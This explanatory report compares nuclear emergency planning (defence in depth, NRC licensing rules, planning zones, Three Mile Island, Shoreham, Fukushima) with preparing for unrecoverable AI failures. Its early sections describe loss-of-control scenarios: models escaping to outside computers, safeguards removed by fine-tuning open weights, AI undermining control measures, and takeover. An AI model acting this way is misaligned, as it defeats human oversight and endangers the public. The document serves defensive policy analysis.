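# Emergency preparedness and recovery requirements when an AI failure may be unrecoverable

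## Emergency preparedness and the meaning of an unrecoverable failure

Emergency preparedness consists of the plans, equipment, authority and practice that an organisation arranges in advance in case prevention fails. It is long established in nuclear power. Before a reactor may run, its operator has to show who will declare an emergency if the safety systems fail and radioactive material escapes, who will tell people nearby to stay indoors or leave, and how everyone involved rehearses.

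Under the same requirement, a company building very capable AI would have to plan for a case in which one of its models is running on computers the company does not own, with its safeguards removed, and is doing damage. Somebody would have to notice, and somebody would need the authority to declare an emergency and switch off whatever the company still could. Banks, hospitals and network operators would need a warning, and it is not obvious who would be responsible for giving it. An AI failure might also leave nobody able to carry out the plan, a possibility that reactor planners do not normally have to consider.

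### Defence in depth

Engineers use the term defence in depth for a series of independent protections, each of which takes over when the one before it fails. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a standard account that an expert group wrote for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), distinguishes barriers from levels. The barriers physically separate the radioactive material from the public. In a water-cooled reactor, they are the fuel itself, the metal cladding around it, the closed cooling circuit and the containment building. The five levels are the equipment and procedures that keep those barriers intact.

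Level 1 is prevention through cautious design, good materials, trained staff and wide margins for error. Level 2 is control, in which instruments and automatic systems detect deviations, such as rising pressure in the coolant, and return the plant to normal. Level 3 covers accidents the designers foresaw, such as a broken coolant pipe, and uses dedicated safety systems to prevent damage to the core. Level 4 covers accidents worse than the design assumed, such as the loss of every train of a safety system at once. Staff then use whatever works, including any available source of fresh water, and try above all to keep the containment building intact. Level 5 begins after a significant radioactive release and takes place offsite, outside the operator's control. Public authorities estimate how much radiation people will receive and order sheltering, evacuation or controls on food, with advice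 from the operator and the regulator.

Early versions of the scheme stopped at Level 3. The industry added Levels 4 and 5 because of operating experience and research on severe accidents, much of it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The five levels are still in use. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) uses them to evaluate plants, and IAEA guidance on small modular reactors also has five levels.

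The IAEA group insists on Level 5 even at a plant whose first four levels look good, partly for the sake of consistency. Every level exists because the level before it might fail, so even when the earlier efforts should work, "it would be inconsistent with defence in depth to dismiss off-site emergency plans". The group also concedes that nobody can guarantee that an accident will stay within the limits the designers assumed. The judgement that the earlier levels are good may itself be wrong. A fire or a flood can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Some weaknesses cannot be calculated at all, and the group includes organisational culture, certain human errors and software reliability among them.

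Operators must maintain the earlier layers of defence even when the last one is in place. Prevention comes first because a plant in its normal state behaves more predictably than a damaged one. An operator may not use accident management to justify a poor design, or keep running with one element of the defence missing because the remaining ones still work.

AI developers have borrowed the term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes systems that combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and monitoring. The developer controls these layers, which correspond to the first three nuclear levels. A counterpart to Level 4 would be an emergency shutdown or cutting the model off from outside networks. Level 5 would cover emergencies that extend beyond the developer's own computers and authority.

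The comparison between reactor accidents and AI incidents is weakest on timing. Most reactor accidents progress slowly from the first fault to core damage, and the IAEA group relies on that interval for diagnosis and repair. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for handling AI systems that have escaped human control, warns that some AI incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. A plan that requires several meetings before anyone acts might therefore work for a reactor but be too slow to be of any use for an AI model.

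### Mitigation, response, recovery and resilience

Four words recur in emergency planning, and people often use them loosely. A burst water pipe in a block of flats keeps them apart.

Mitigation is anything that reduces the damage, such as a floor drain, a leak alarm, or a valve on each landing that keeps one flat's burst pipe from flooding six. (Nuclear engineers use the word more broadly, to include the offsite emergency response.) Response is what people do while the water is running. A tenant rings the caretaker, who closes the valve, and the neighbours below move their furniture. Recovery starts once the water has stopped, and involves drying the walls, replacing the floor and finding out why the pipe burst. Resilience is the building's capacity to keep functioning throughout. If the landing valve sticks and the caretaker has to close the main, the whole building loses its water supply.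 A roof tank can cover that for two days, but without one the caretaker will hesitate before closing the main.

That hesitation matters for AI as well. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a drastic shutdown of networks or power if they know that food, medicine and government can continue without them. Resilience therefore affects the response itself and has to be built long before the emergency. Bengio and colleagues define resilience more broadly, as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, which includes recovery and some of mitigation. They find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harm from AI.

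### Models, weights, agents and superintelligence

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from data. Training repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. The weights are a file, which matters for emergency planning because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, in as many copies as the hardware allows. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights for download, and these models are called open-weight models. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and can use this to remove the developer's safeguards.

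An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision. It can write and run programs, create files, act on websites and hand parts of the work to other agents. An agent with access to a company's network can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and research. In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library treats it as hypothetical and notes that experts dispute whether it would endanger human existence. They also dispute whether any emergency plan could work against such a system.

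### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running without anyone in control of it, and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. This definition excludes a model that gives false answers or ignores an instruction, as well as a runaway program that an engineer can stop by closing an account.

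The glossary of the same assessment instead uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", as does *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The people on duty know at the time whether they can see a path to regaining control, but they may learn only afterwards, if at all, whether regaining it was impossible. A rule for declaring an emergency would have to rest on what they know at the time. A report listed on Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* page reviewed the definitions in use, found them diverse, and proposed three grades instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

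The definitions also differ on how control is lost. In the active form, an AI system undermines the measures meant to control it, perhaps because someone built it to or because it is misaligned, meaning that its behaviour conflicts with what its developers or users intended. In the passive form, people stop exercising control. According to the House of Lords Library, this happens because decisions are too fast or too opaque to check, staff trust the machine too much, or competitors have already automated the same work. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active form, while the *Singapore Consensus* includes both. Emergency planning fits the active form better, because when people give up control gradually over ten years, there is no obvious point at which to raise the alarm.

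Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control would require three conditions together: AI systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes the evidence so far as evidence of particular component capabilities, not of the ability to bring about full loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes "weak plausibility" but still recommends continued monitoring, arguing that clearer concepts and better measurement guard against both overreaction and inaction.

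A failure that seems unlikely may still warrant the last layer of protection, since nuclear authorities write offsite plans for conditions they consider very unlikely. But they can base their estimates on decades of reactor operation. Nobody has a comparable record for AI, so low and high estimates of the likelihood of failure both deserve less trust.

Gruetzemacher builds his framework on the two halves of the definition. Where regaining control is extremely costly, people still need a plan for what to do after the failure. They first contain the system by cutting it off from the computers, networks and power it depends on. Then they remove it permanently, a step he calls threat neutralization, because otherwise the danger returns as soon as the networks come back. Recovery follows. Containment may account for a large part of the cost, since cutting power to stop an AI system also cuts power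 to life-support equipment.

Gruetzemacher's framework has no response plan for scenarios in which regaining control is impossible. The only useful work is to make such scenarios less feasible beforehand. His examples are hardware that prevents autonomous machines from operating without cryptographic authorisation, and physical switches, under human control, that can quickly shut down energy infrastructure. If such measures close off the easiest routes to a takeover, a scenario that was irreversible becomes one that people could reverse, though with extreme losses, and planning for the aftermath makes sense again. He adds that being unable to regain control need not mean extinction. People could survive in a permanently worse future where they no longer make the decisions.

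Nuclear practice already applies this reasoning on a small scale. If a reactor's pressure vessel, the steel shell around the core, suddenly breaks, independent later levels of defence may not be feasible. The IAEA group's remedy is to take several precautions beforehand, through the choice of steel, periodic inspection, siting and extra margins. Engineers can identify the vessel in advance as the part that must not fail, but with AI it is much harder to tell where recovery stops being difficult and becomes impossible. Gruetzemacher places the worst incidents he would still respond to at or near that point. Responders would probably have to begin without knowing whether recovery was possible.

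### Three senses of unrecoverable

An unrecoverable failure is one after which no person or institution can restore control or undo the decisive harm. The term covers three conditions that planners have to treat differently.

One reason a failure may be unrecoverable is that nobody can recall the model. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, limit or revoke their access, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that none of these measures work on a downloaded copy. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle to casual misuse, though not to someone who already has the file. Theft of the weights has much the same result as publication. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that thousands of open-weight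 text models have versions fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

This condition affects the parts of a plan that cover shutdown, rollback (replacing a model in service with an earlier version) and recall. The plan has to state which copies the developer can stop and which it cannot, and treat the release of weights as irreversible. Once copies are outside the developer's control, responders shift from trying to retrieve the model to protecting whatever it could damage. The condition may not be an emergency on its own, because a weak model can be impossible to recall and still fairly harmless.

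A failure can also be unrecoverable because nobody can undo the harm, as when people have died, a secret has become public, or a pathogen is spreading. This can be true even if the developer has stopped every copy of the model and every ministry is working normally. Limiting the harm depends on how early somebody raises the alarm and how quickly people outside can protect themselves, so this condition sets the standard for detection, declaration and protective action. A dose of radiation cannot be undone either, which is why the IAEA group wants sheltering and evacuation planned and ready within a specified time. Recovery can still restore services and compensate survivors.

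In the gravest case, nobody is left who can act. Officials may have lost their communications, their power supply, their authority over the machines, or their lives. Most of a plan depends on someone to carry it out, so only the arrangements that work without an order are still useful. Gruetzemacher suggests automatic cut-offs that disconnect if someone tampers with them, and standing instructions for people who control infrastructure to follow if no directive reaches them. Both carry a serious risk, because a false alarm could black out a country.

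These conditions can follow one another. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow period in which a highly capable system has begun to operate independently but still depends on identifiable computers and networks, because it has not yet spread or built up redundancy. The developer may then be unable to recall the model, while authorities can still reach the machines it runs on. Most of the response to a loss of control has to happen in that period, and nobody can say with confidence whether it would last weeks or minutes.

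## What a nuclear licence requires for the time after the barriers fail

In the United States, emergency planning, the last level of defence in depth, is a condition of the licence. Under the *Emergency plans* section of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.47), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, may not issue a first operating licence for a power reactor until it finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. The company may not run the reactor at full power without a credible plan for the people who live around it, however good the reactor is.

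The finding covers both ability and intention, because a county may refuse to use the sirens and buses it owns, or be willing to help but have no buses. The NRC does not define "reasonable assurance" as a particular probability of success, so the finding is a judgement based on the evidence.

There are exceptions. The NRC does not repeat the finding when it renews a licence. A new plant may load fuel and run tests at up to 5 percent of rated power based on its onsite plans alone, because a core that has barely run contains relatively little radioactive material. An applicant whose plans fall short can also argue that the deficiencies are not significant for that plant, that temporary measures make up for them, or that there are other compelling reasons to let it operate.

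The NRC introduced the condition in August 1980, the year after Three Mile Island. According to the text of the rule, which Cutchin (1980) forwarded to a licensing board as counsel for the NRC's staff, the commissioners had concluded from the accident that careful siting and engineered safety features were not enough, and that the authorities also had to be able to protect people during an accident. The rule also covered running plants. If the NRC found serious deficiencies in the emergency plans around a reactor and nobody corrected them within four months, it would decide whether to shut the reactor down. It could order an immediate shutdown if public safety required one.

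### Sixteen standards and the division of work

To judge the plans, the NRC uses sixteen planning standards. Grouped by function, they require the following.

| Function | What the plans must provide |
|---|---|
| Responsibility (4 standards) | Assigned duties for the operator and for state and local bodies; enough staff on every shift; arrangements for outside help; someone in charge of keeping the plans current |
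| Classification (1) | A standard scale of emergencies, with thresholds tied to plant conditions and releases |
| Notification (3) | Procedures for warning officials and the public; prompt communications; information for residents before any accident |
| Assessment (2) | Emergency facilities and equipment; means of monitoring and estimating the effects offsite |
| Protective action (3) | A range of actions for the public; exposure guidelines for emergency workers; medical care for contaminated casualties |
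| Exercises (2) | Periodic exercises and drills, with correction of faults; training for everyone who may have to help |
| Recovery (1) | General plans for recovery and re-entry |

The requirements for recovery are the least detailed. The NRC's *Appendix E to Part 50*, which contains the detailed requirements behind the standards, adds only that the plan must describe how the operator will decide when people may re-enter the plant and when it may run again. The appendix sets no standard for decontaminating a town or deciding when its residents may go home.

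The operator monitors the plant, declares an emergency, notifies the authorities and recommends what the public should do. A public official makes the decision. The NRC's *Public Protective Actions During a General Emergency* (2025) gives a state governor and an incident commander as examples. The operator has no power to order an evacuation, and the governor relies on its recommendation because they cannot see the control room instruments.

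Before the NRC issues a licence, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster response, reviews the state and local plans. FEMA bases its finding mainly on the plans, although it may use other information it already has. The NRC reviews the operator's plan and makes the overall finding, taking FEMA's findings into account. In a licensing hearing, FEMA's finding stands unless someone rebuts it.

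This division of work makes an operator's licence depend on governments that the NRC cannot command. Some commenters on the 1980 rule objected that it gave state and local officials a veto over nuclear power. The commissioners replied that those officials could already block a reactor through zoning and other laws. But they conceded that local governments must periodically renew their commitment to emergency planning, whereas zoning is generally settled once.

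In 1987, during a dispute over the Shoreham plant in New York, where local government refused to take part in emergency planning, the NRC added a rule that its *Regulations, Guidance, and Generic Communications* calls the "Realism Rule". When a government refuses to take part, the operator may submit its own offsite plan if it has made a sustained, good-faith effort to win the government's cooperation. The NRC then assumes that officials would do their best in a real emergency, and may presume that they would generally follow the operator's plan. A government can rebut the presumption, for example by producing an adequate plan of its own. It is plausible that officials would do their best, but assuming so allows the NRC to find that measures "will be taken" by people who have declined to prepare for them.

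### Emergency classes and time limits

Every plant uses the same four emergency classes, and each higher class activates more of the emergency organisation. The lowest, the notification of unusual event, covers a fault that may reduce the plant's safety but from which the operator expects no release that needs an offsite response. An alert means that the plant's safety has been, or may be, substantially reduced. In a site area emergency, systems needed to protect the public have failed or probably will, but the operator does not expect doses beyond the site boundary to reach the level at which the authorities recommend protective action.

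The highest class is the general emergency. According to the NRC, it applies when the core is melting or otherwise substantially damaged, or is about to be, and the containment may fail. It also applies when attackers have taken physical control of the facility. In either case, doses offsite can reasonably be expected to exceed the federal guide levels.

Staff choose the emergency class using thresholds called emergency action levels, which the operator writes in advance. A threshold might be a certain pressure in the containment building or reading on a radiation monitor. State and local authorities agree to the initial set, the NRC approves it, and the operator reviews it with the state and local authorities every year. Because many of the thresholds concern the condition of the plant, the operator can declare an emergency before any radiation has escaped.

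The NRC requires operators to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes after the instruments show that a threshold has been passed. They may not treat the 15 minutes as a grace period for repairs that would avoid a declaration. They must be able to notify the state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. If the situation is urgent enough, the public warning system should then be able to reach essentially everyone in the inner planning zone within about 15 minutes. If each step took the full time, residents would hear the first warning about 45 minutes after the instruments showed the problem.

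The limit on notification goes back to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 and the assumption that radioactive material could begin to escape as little as 30 minutes after an accident starts. An operator who took all the permitted time would therefore warn residents after the fastest assumed release had begun, so the NRC has good reason to also require operators to declare an emergency as soon as they have identified the right emergency class. More recent NRC studies of severe accidents suggest that releases would begin later, and in 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the timing of declarations, notifications and recommendations.

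Several other requirements in Appendix E are meant to keep the warning from failing for ordinary reasons. There must be a backup method of alerting the public and backup power for communications systems. Operators test their links to neighbouring governments and the NRC every month. A separate data line sends the NRC near real-time readings on the core, the containment, any release and the weather. The operator must also have an emergency operations facility, usually 10 to 25 miles from the site, and another place where staff can work if the site is under attack.

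### Exercises

The operator and the surrounding governments must hold a full-participation exercise within the two years before a new site's first reactor receives a full-power licence. The NRC defines full participation as physically and actively taking part, with enough people and equipment mobilised to show that the organisations could respond to the accident in the scenario. If the exercise takes place more than a year before the licence is issued, the operator must rehearse its onsite plan again.

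After that, both the onsite and offsite plans need an exercise every two years. The operator submits the scenario to the NRC at least 60 days before each exercise and runs smaller drills between exercises. In a drill, staff may stop for instruction and work through a problem themselves, which they have less opportunity to do in a formal exercise.

Exercise scenarios have to vary over an eight-year cycle so that staff do not just learn the expected answers. During each cycle, the operator must practise responding to an attack on the site, responding to an accident that starts in or quickly reaches one of the two highest emergency classes, and using outside resources. It must also practise for an event with little or no radioactive release that requires no action to protect the public, and for one that requires the strategies plants keep for events beyond their design. States practise protecting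 food and water at least once per cycle.

Each exercise and drill ends with a formal critique, and the operator must correct any weaknesses found. If an exercise goes so badly that the NRC, in consultation with FEMA, can no longer find reasonable assurance, the participants must hold a remedial exercise.

The NRC does not require members of the public to take part in emergency exercises, so an exercise tests whether officials can decide on an evacuation and announce it, but not whether 50,000 people can drive away. Planners depend on evacuation time estimates for that. Operators recalculate these estimates after every census, and between censuses if population growth adds 25 percent or 30 minutes, whichever is less, to the longest estimate.

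### How the planning zones got their size

A large reactor has two emergency planning zones. The inner zone has a radius of about 10 miles (16 km) and covers the plume exposure pathway, the NRC's term for radiation that people receive from the passing cloud, by breathing its contents, or from contaminated ground. Planners prepare actions there that officials can order at once, chiefly evacuation and sheltering, and consider handing out potassium iodide tablets, which keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid gland. The outer zone has a radius of about 50 miles (80 km) and covers food and water. Milk from a contaminated pasture can harm people who were never near the cloud, but officials usually have time to test it and stop its sale.

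The two distances come from NUREG-0396, a 1978 study by the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The study started from the EPA's protective action guides, each of which is a projected dose at which a particular protective action becomes worth its costs and risks. For evacuation and sheltering, the range begins at 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years.

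The study then calculated how the dose would fall with distance in different weather for a range of accidents, from those that reactor designers had planned for to core melts analysed in the Reactor Safety Study. A distance of 10 miles met three tests. Beyond it, doses from the planned-for accidents would generally not exceed the guides, nor would doses from most core melts. In the worst core melts, doses beyond 10 miles could exceed the guides, but would generally not be high enough to threaten lives immediately. According to the study, detailed planning within 10 miles would also give officials a base from which to extend the response.

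The study set the distance for food at 50 miles because the chance of exceeding the food guides there was comparable to the chance of exceeding the plume guides at 10 miles.

The 10-mile line therefore marks the area where officials need to have made their decisions before an accident. Harm can extend beyond it, and in a bad enough accident officials would have to act there too. The line is not a true circle, because planners adjust it to roads, terrain, population and county lines.

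### Smaller reactors and smaller zones

If the size of a zone follows from calculated doses, a reactor that could release much less radioactive material should need a smaller zone. For years the NRC has allowed zones to be sized case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for reactors below 250 megawatts thermal (a large commercial reactor produces 3,000 or more). Its final rule *Emergency preparedness for small modular reactors and other new technologies* (2023) went further and added section 50.160.

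Section 50.160 is a performance-based alternative to the sixteen standards. An operator that chooses it must show in drills and exercises that its staff can carry out the main functions of a response, including classifying the event, recommending protective actions, assessing radiation and maintaining command. The NRC gives the operator more freedom in organising the work. Under the current text, the option is open to small modular reactors, reactors not cooled by ordinary water, and research reactors and similar facilities.

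To size the zone, the applicant estimates how likely each of a range of accidents is, how much material it would release, how quickly, and in what weather. The zone must cover the area where a person could receive more than 1 rem over 96 hours and where people would need prompt protective measures arranged in advance. If that area ends at the site boundary, the NRC does not require offsite radiological plans or ask FEMA to judge them. The surrounding towns would then rely on their general emergency plans for fires, floods and chemical spills.

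The calculation is less exact than the criterion makes it seem. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed NRC rule of July 2026, puts the inherent variability in such estimates on the order of kilometres for doses below 25 rem, so the uncertainty can be larger than a zone less than 2 miles in radius. The NRC therefore advises against treating 1 rem as a strict limit at the boundary, and wants applicants to also consider how likely the accident is and whether it would need prompt action.

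The NRC uses the same reasoning for closed reactors. Its 2022 proposal on decommissioning would reduce the planning standards in four steps as the danger declines. One step comes when the spent fuel has decayed enough that it would take at least 10 hours to reach ignition temperature, even with all the cooling water gone and no heat escaping. The amount of radioactive material may still be very large by then, but responders would have those hours to find water or evacuate people nearby, so they need to arrange less of the response beforehand.

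A zone that ends at the fence is hard to reconcile with the IAEA expert group's view that confidence in the earlier levels of defence was no reason to dismiss offsite plans. The NRC's best answer is that a small zone is based on how much the reactor could release, whereas the IAEA group was warning against relying on equipment that prevents a release. That answer is convincing only if the calculation includes the accidents that matter, and the IAEA group was concerned that some weaknesses cannot be calculated.

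### The changes proposed in 2026

The rules may soon change considerably. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, by November 23, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). The latest amendment to section 50.47, from March 2026, applied the existing condition to reactors licensed under Part 53, a new framework intended to suit any type of reactor.

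The July proposal would go much further. It would open section 50.160 to every reactor, including the large ones now in service. The inner zone would generally have a radius of about 2 to 10 miles, and applicants for reactors below 300 megawatts of thermal power could rely on a zone that ends at the site boundary. Applicants would no longer have to submit state and local response plans, but they would have to consult those governments and describe the consultation to the NRC. FEMA would not review that description. An exercise would still be required before a new plant starts, but no longer within a two-year window.

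The NRC argues that decades of research have shown that the 1978 calculations overstate the danger. It also points out that a needlessly large evacuation can do harm, and that its proposed distances resemble international practice, though the resemblance is only partial. For reactors above 1,000 megawatts, the IAEA recommends a precautionary zone of 3 to 5 km, where people take protective action before any significant release, and a second zone around it, 15 to 30 km in radius, where authorities also prepare urgent protective actions.

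Existing licensees could apply for a smaller zone only after state, local and tribal authorities had agreed to it. The proposal would also require plans to describe appropriate action both inside and outside the zone. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that he hoped to put a final rule before the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Until the NRC adopts one, the 10-mile zone and the requirement to submit state and local plans remain in force.

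### Chemical sites under Seveso III

The European Union imposes a related duty on chemical plants through the Seveso III directive of 2012, named after an Italian town contaminated by dioxin from a chemical plant in 1976. At sites that hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances, the operator must write an internal emergency plan and give public authorities the information they need to write an external plan for the surrounding area. The authorities must consult the public about the external plan. Operators and authorities must review and test their plans at least every three years.

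These duties apply to a site if it holds enough of a listed substance, and the directive sets no standard radius for planning. Authorities can waive the external plan, giving their reasons, if the operator's safety report shows no need for one. Permission to operate depends less on emergency planning than it does under the American nuclear rules. A new site must have its internal plan before it starts work, but the authorities have up to two years after receiving the operator's information to finish the external plan, so production can begin without it. But they must prohibit operation if the operator's measures to prevent or limit a major accident are seriously deficient.

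### The assumptions behind the rules

The nuclear rules rest on five assumptions about the hazard, which the NRC seldom has to state because reactors generally satisfy them.

Nuclear emergency planning depends on the hazard being bounded. A reactor contains a quantity of radioactive material that engineers can estimate, and the dose falls as the material spreads and decays. Without that limit, nobody could have derived a 10-mile emergency planning zone from calculated doses or justified a smaller one for a smaller reactor. The limit need not be exact, since officials can extend the response, but they need a reasonable idea of the worst case.

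The rules also depend on a fixed, known location. Planners measure every distance from the reactor, so they can name the counties involved, place the sirens and time the evacuation routes years ahead. The officials who would have to order an evacuation know before the plant opens that they have that responsibility. Seveso III depends on a fixed location in the same way for chemical plants.

Emergency plans also depend on having time to act. The sequence of 15-minute limits is useful only if an accident gives warning before its worst effects occur, and if people can diagnose it, telephone each other and respond faster than it develops. The 10-hour criterion for spent fuel makes this explicit, since the NRC would require less preparation where the hazard allows more time.

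The fourth assumption is that a protective action exists and does more good than harm. Someone in the path of a plume can usually reduce the dose by going indoors or leaving. Whether leaving is worth it depends on the dose avoided and on the person. For a frail nursing home patient, the move may be more dangerous than the radiation. In 2020 Thomas McKenna petitioned the NRC to require that protective actions in a general emergency be likely to do more good than harm, counting the health effects of long displacement. The NRC agreed in July 2025 to consider the issue in its rulemaking. The EPA already weighs the risks of acting against those of radiation in its guides, so the dispute is over whether planners have given enough weight to the harm of displacement.

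Finally, the hazard does not react to the plan. A radioactive cloud moves with the wind, whatever the evacuation routes are. Operators can therefore send every household in the inner zone a description of the planned response each year without making the response less effective. Human attackers are a partial exception, so Appendix E requires exercises with attack scenarios, a staging area away from the site, and a way for agencies to authenticate emergency messages. The details of the authentication method are kept out of the plan. Even after a successful attack, though, the escaped material behaves as it would after a pipe break, and the same sheltering and evacuation plans apply.

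## How emergency plans performed in real accidents

Regulators approve an emergency plan before it is needed, so they have to predict whether it will work. Three accidents show how such predictions have turned out. A fourth case, a finished reactor on Long Island, shows what can happen when local government refuses to take part in emergency planning.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On March 28, 1979, a mechanical fault at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, made much worse by operators' mistakes, severely damaged the core of one reactor. At the time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required offsite emergency planning only within a "low population zone", which extended 2 miles from this plant. Pennsylvania required plans out to 5 miles. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that no community within those 5 miles had an emergency plan and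 that the county plans lacked detailed evacuation arrangements. It attributed the neglect partly to the NRC's confidence in reactor safeguards and partly to the agency's wish not to alarm the public.

For about two days the NRC did not understand how serious the accident at Three Mile Island was. On Friday, March 30, its senior staff recommended an evacuation because of a radiation reading of 1,200 millirem per hour. According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account on the website of the campaign group TMIA, the staff had not confirmed the reading and did not know whether it came from inside or outside the site. The official who telephoned the state apparently chose the distance of 10 miles downwind on his own.

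The governor, Dick Thornburgh, received conflicting advice that morning. His radiation bureau told him that, based on measured levels, nobody needed to act. The NRC's chairman, worried about what might escape next, recommended that pregnant women and young children leave the area. At about 12:30 p.m. Thornburgh gave that advice to those within 5 miles, and many other people also left. The emergency classes introduced later address this dispute by depending partly on the condition of the plant.

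Over the weekend, some NRC officials wrongly concluded that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might soon explode, and local authorities hurriedly wrote evacuation plans for 10 and 20 miles. The wider zones included several hospitals, whose administrators said they would need much longer to move their patients than the few hours' warning the NRC expected to give. Nobody had enough potassium iodide for the population within 20 miles, though government and industry delivered large supplies within two days of deciding to get it. From Saturday, the state's emergency director was left out of the governor's briefings, and county officials had to follow the accident on the news.

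The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that nobody offsite received more than 70 millirem, less than a tenth of the dose at which the EPA's guides begin to recommend evacuation. The main effect on health was severe but short-lived distress. The containment building kept in most of the radiation, so the confusion outside did little physical harm. The accident therefore shows how badly prepared officials were, but not how many people would have been hurt if they had needed to act.

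The commission recommended that the NRC issue an operating licence only after reviewing and approving the state and local emergency plans, and the NRC adopted its licensing condition the following August. A few weeks earlier, Congress had passed a law that let the NRC issue a licence based on a plan written by the utility if no state or local plan met the NRC's guidelines and the utility's plan gave reasonable assurance of public safety.

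### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) needed that alternative for its Shoreham plant. According to an NRC appeal ruling, the plant's entire 10-mile planning zone lay either in Suffolk County or on the water. One county government was therefore responsible for nearly everyone who might have to leave. The county began work on a plan in 1982, but in February 1983 it told the NRC that preparedness at Shoreham "does not and will not exist" and asked the agency to end the licensing proceeding.

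A federal court ruled in February 1986 that Suffolk County could not make it a crime to play the part of county officials in an emergency test (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). But a federal appeals court held the following year that the county could stay out of emergency planning (*Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy, Inc. v. County of Suffolk*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1987).

LILCO held its first offsite exercise three days after the 1986 ruling. A licensing board found the exercise too limited to meet the NRC's requirements, and the agency's appeal board agreed. (The New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996) says that federal officials approved the plan after this test, which is hard to square with the ruling.)

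The realism rule grew out of this dispute. In a 1986 decision on Shoreham, the NRC reasoned that state and county officials would be legally required to help in a serious accident, and would use LILCO's plan because it was "clearly superior to no plan at all". When the agency put this reasoning into its regulations in 1987, Massachusetts, New York and several other parties sued.

The federal appeals court in Boston upheld the rule in September 1988, in an opinion reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. United States* (1989). The judges held that a government's refusal to plan does not indicate how it would behave in an actual emergency. They also noted that governments prefer a planned response to an improvised one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the groups that sued, objected that officials would need resources as well as good intentions. The court replied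 that the rule did not assume they had the resources, and said no more about it. The court had to decide only whether the NRC's prediction was reasonable. No accident at Shoreham ever tested that prediction.

LILCO meanwhile set up its own emergency organisation of employees and contractors, with 150 percent of the staff the plan required. It held quarterly drills and planned to evacuate the workers' families, so that no worker would have to choose between family and duty. If county officials arrived after all, LILCO's workers would explain each job and then either help the officials do it or hand it over to them.

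Murley (1990), who directed reactor regulation at the NRC, conceded that it would be "clearly preferable" for the state and county to join the planning and exercises, but he found the plan at least as good as those at many other sites, which relied on volunteers. FEMA judged preparedness adequate after a three-day exercise in June 1988, and the NRC granted a full-power licence on April 20, 1989.

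By then LILCO had already agreed not to run the plant. In a settlement with the governor that February, it promised to transfer Shoreham to a state authority for $1 in return for help restoring its finances. The plant had cost about $5.6 billion, against an early estimate of $65–75 million. A state appeals court found that by 1986 the emergency plan was "essentially the only impediment" to full operation, while the unused plant was costing about $30 million a month (N.Y. App. Div., 1990). The refusal to plan contributed to years of delay that LILCO could not afford, although it did not give the state a legal veto. Public opposition also grew after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and a study for the state authority found that electricity would be cheaper without Shoreham.

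Shoreham never ran commercially, but the NRC allowed low-power tests in 1985, before anyone had settled the offsite plan, and even those tests made parts of the plant radioactive. LILCO went ahead because it thought a full licence was probable. Decommissioning then cost $181.5 million, according to the New York State Comptroller. The President's Commission had recommended in 1979 that regulators resolve safety questions before a company makes its major financial commitments. Shoreham is a good argument for settling emergency plans before then too.

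### Fukushima, 2011

After an accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers in 1999, Japan set up offsite centres near its nuclear plants, where national and local officials were to meet, share information and coordinate protective action. The centre for the Fukushima Daiichi plant was about 5 km from the reactors.

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's external power supply, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down over the next few days. The earthquake also cut power and communications at the offsite centre and damaged the roads, so many of the officials who were supposed to meet there never arrived. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, although government inspectors had pointed out the problem in 2009. Staff abandoned the centre on March 15 and moved to the prefectural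 capital. The IAEA group had warned that a single event could both cause an accident and cripple the response, as happened here.

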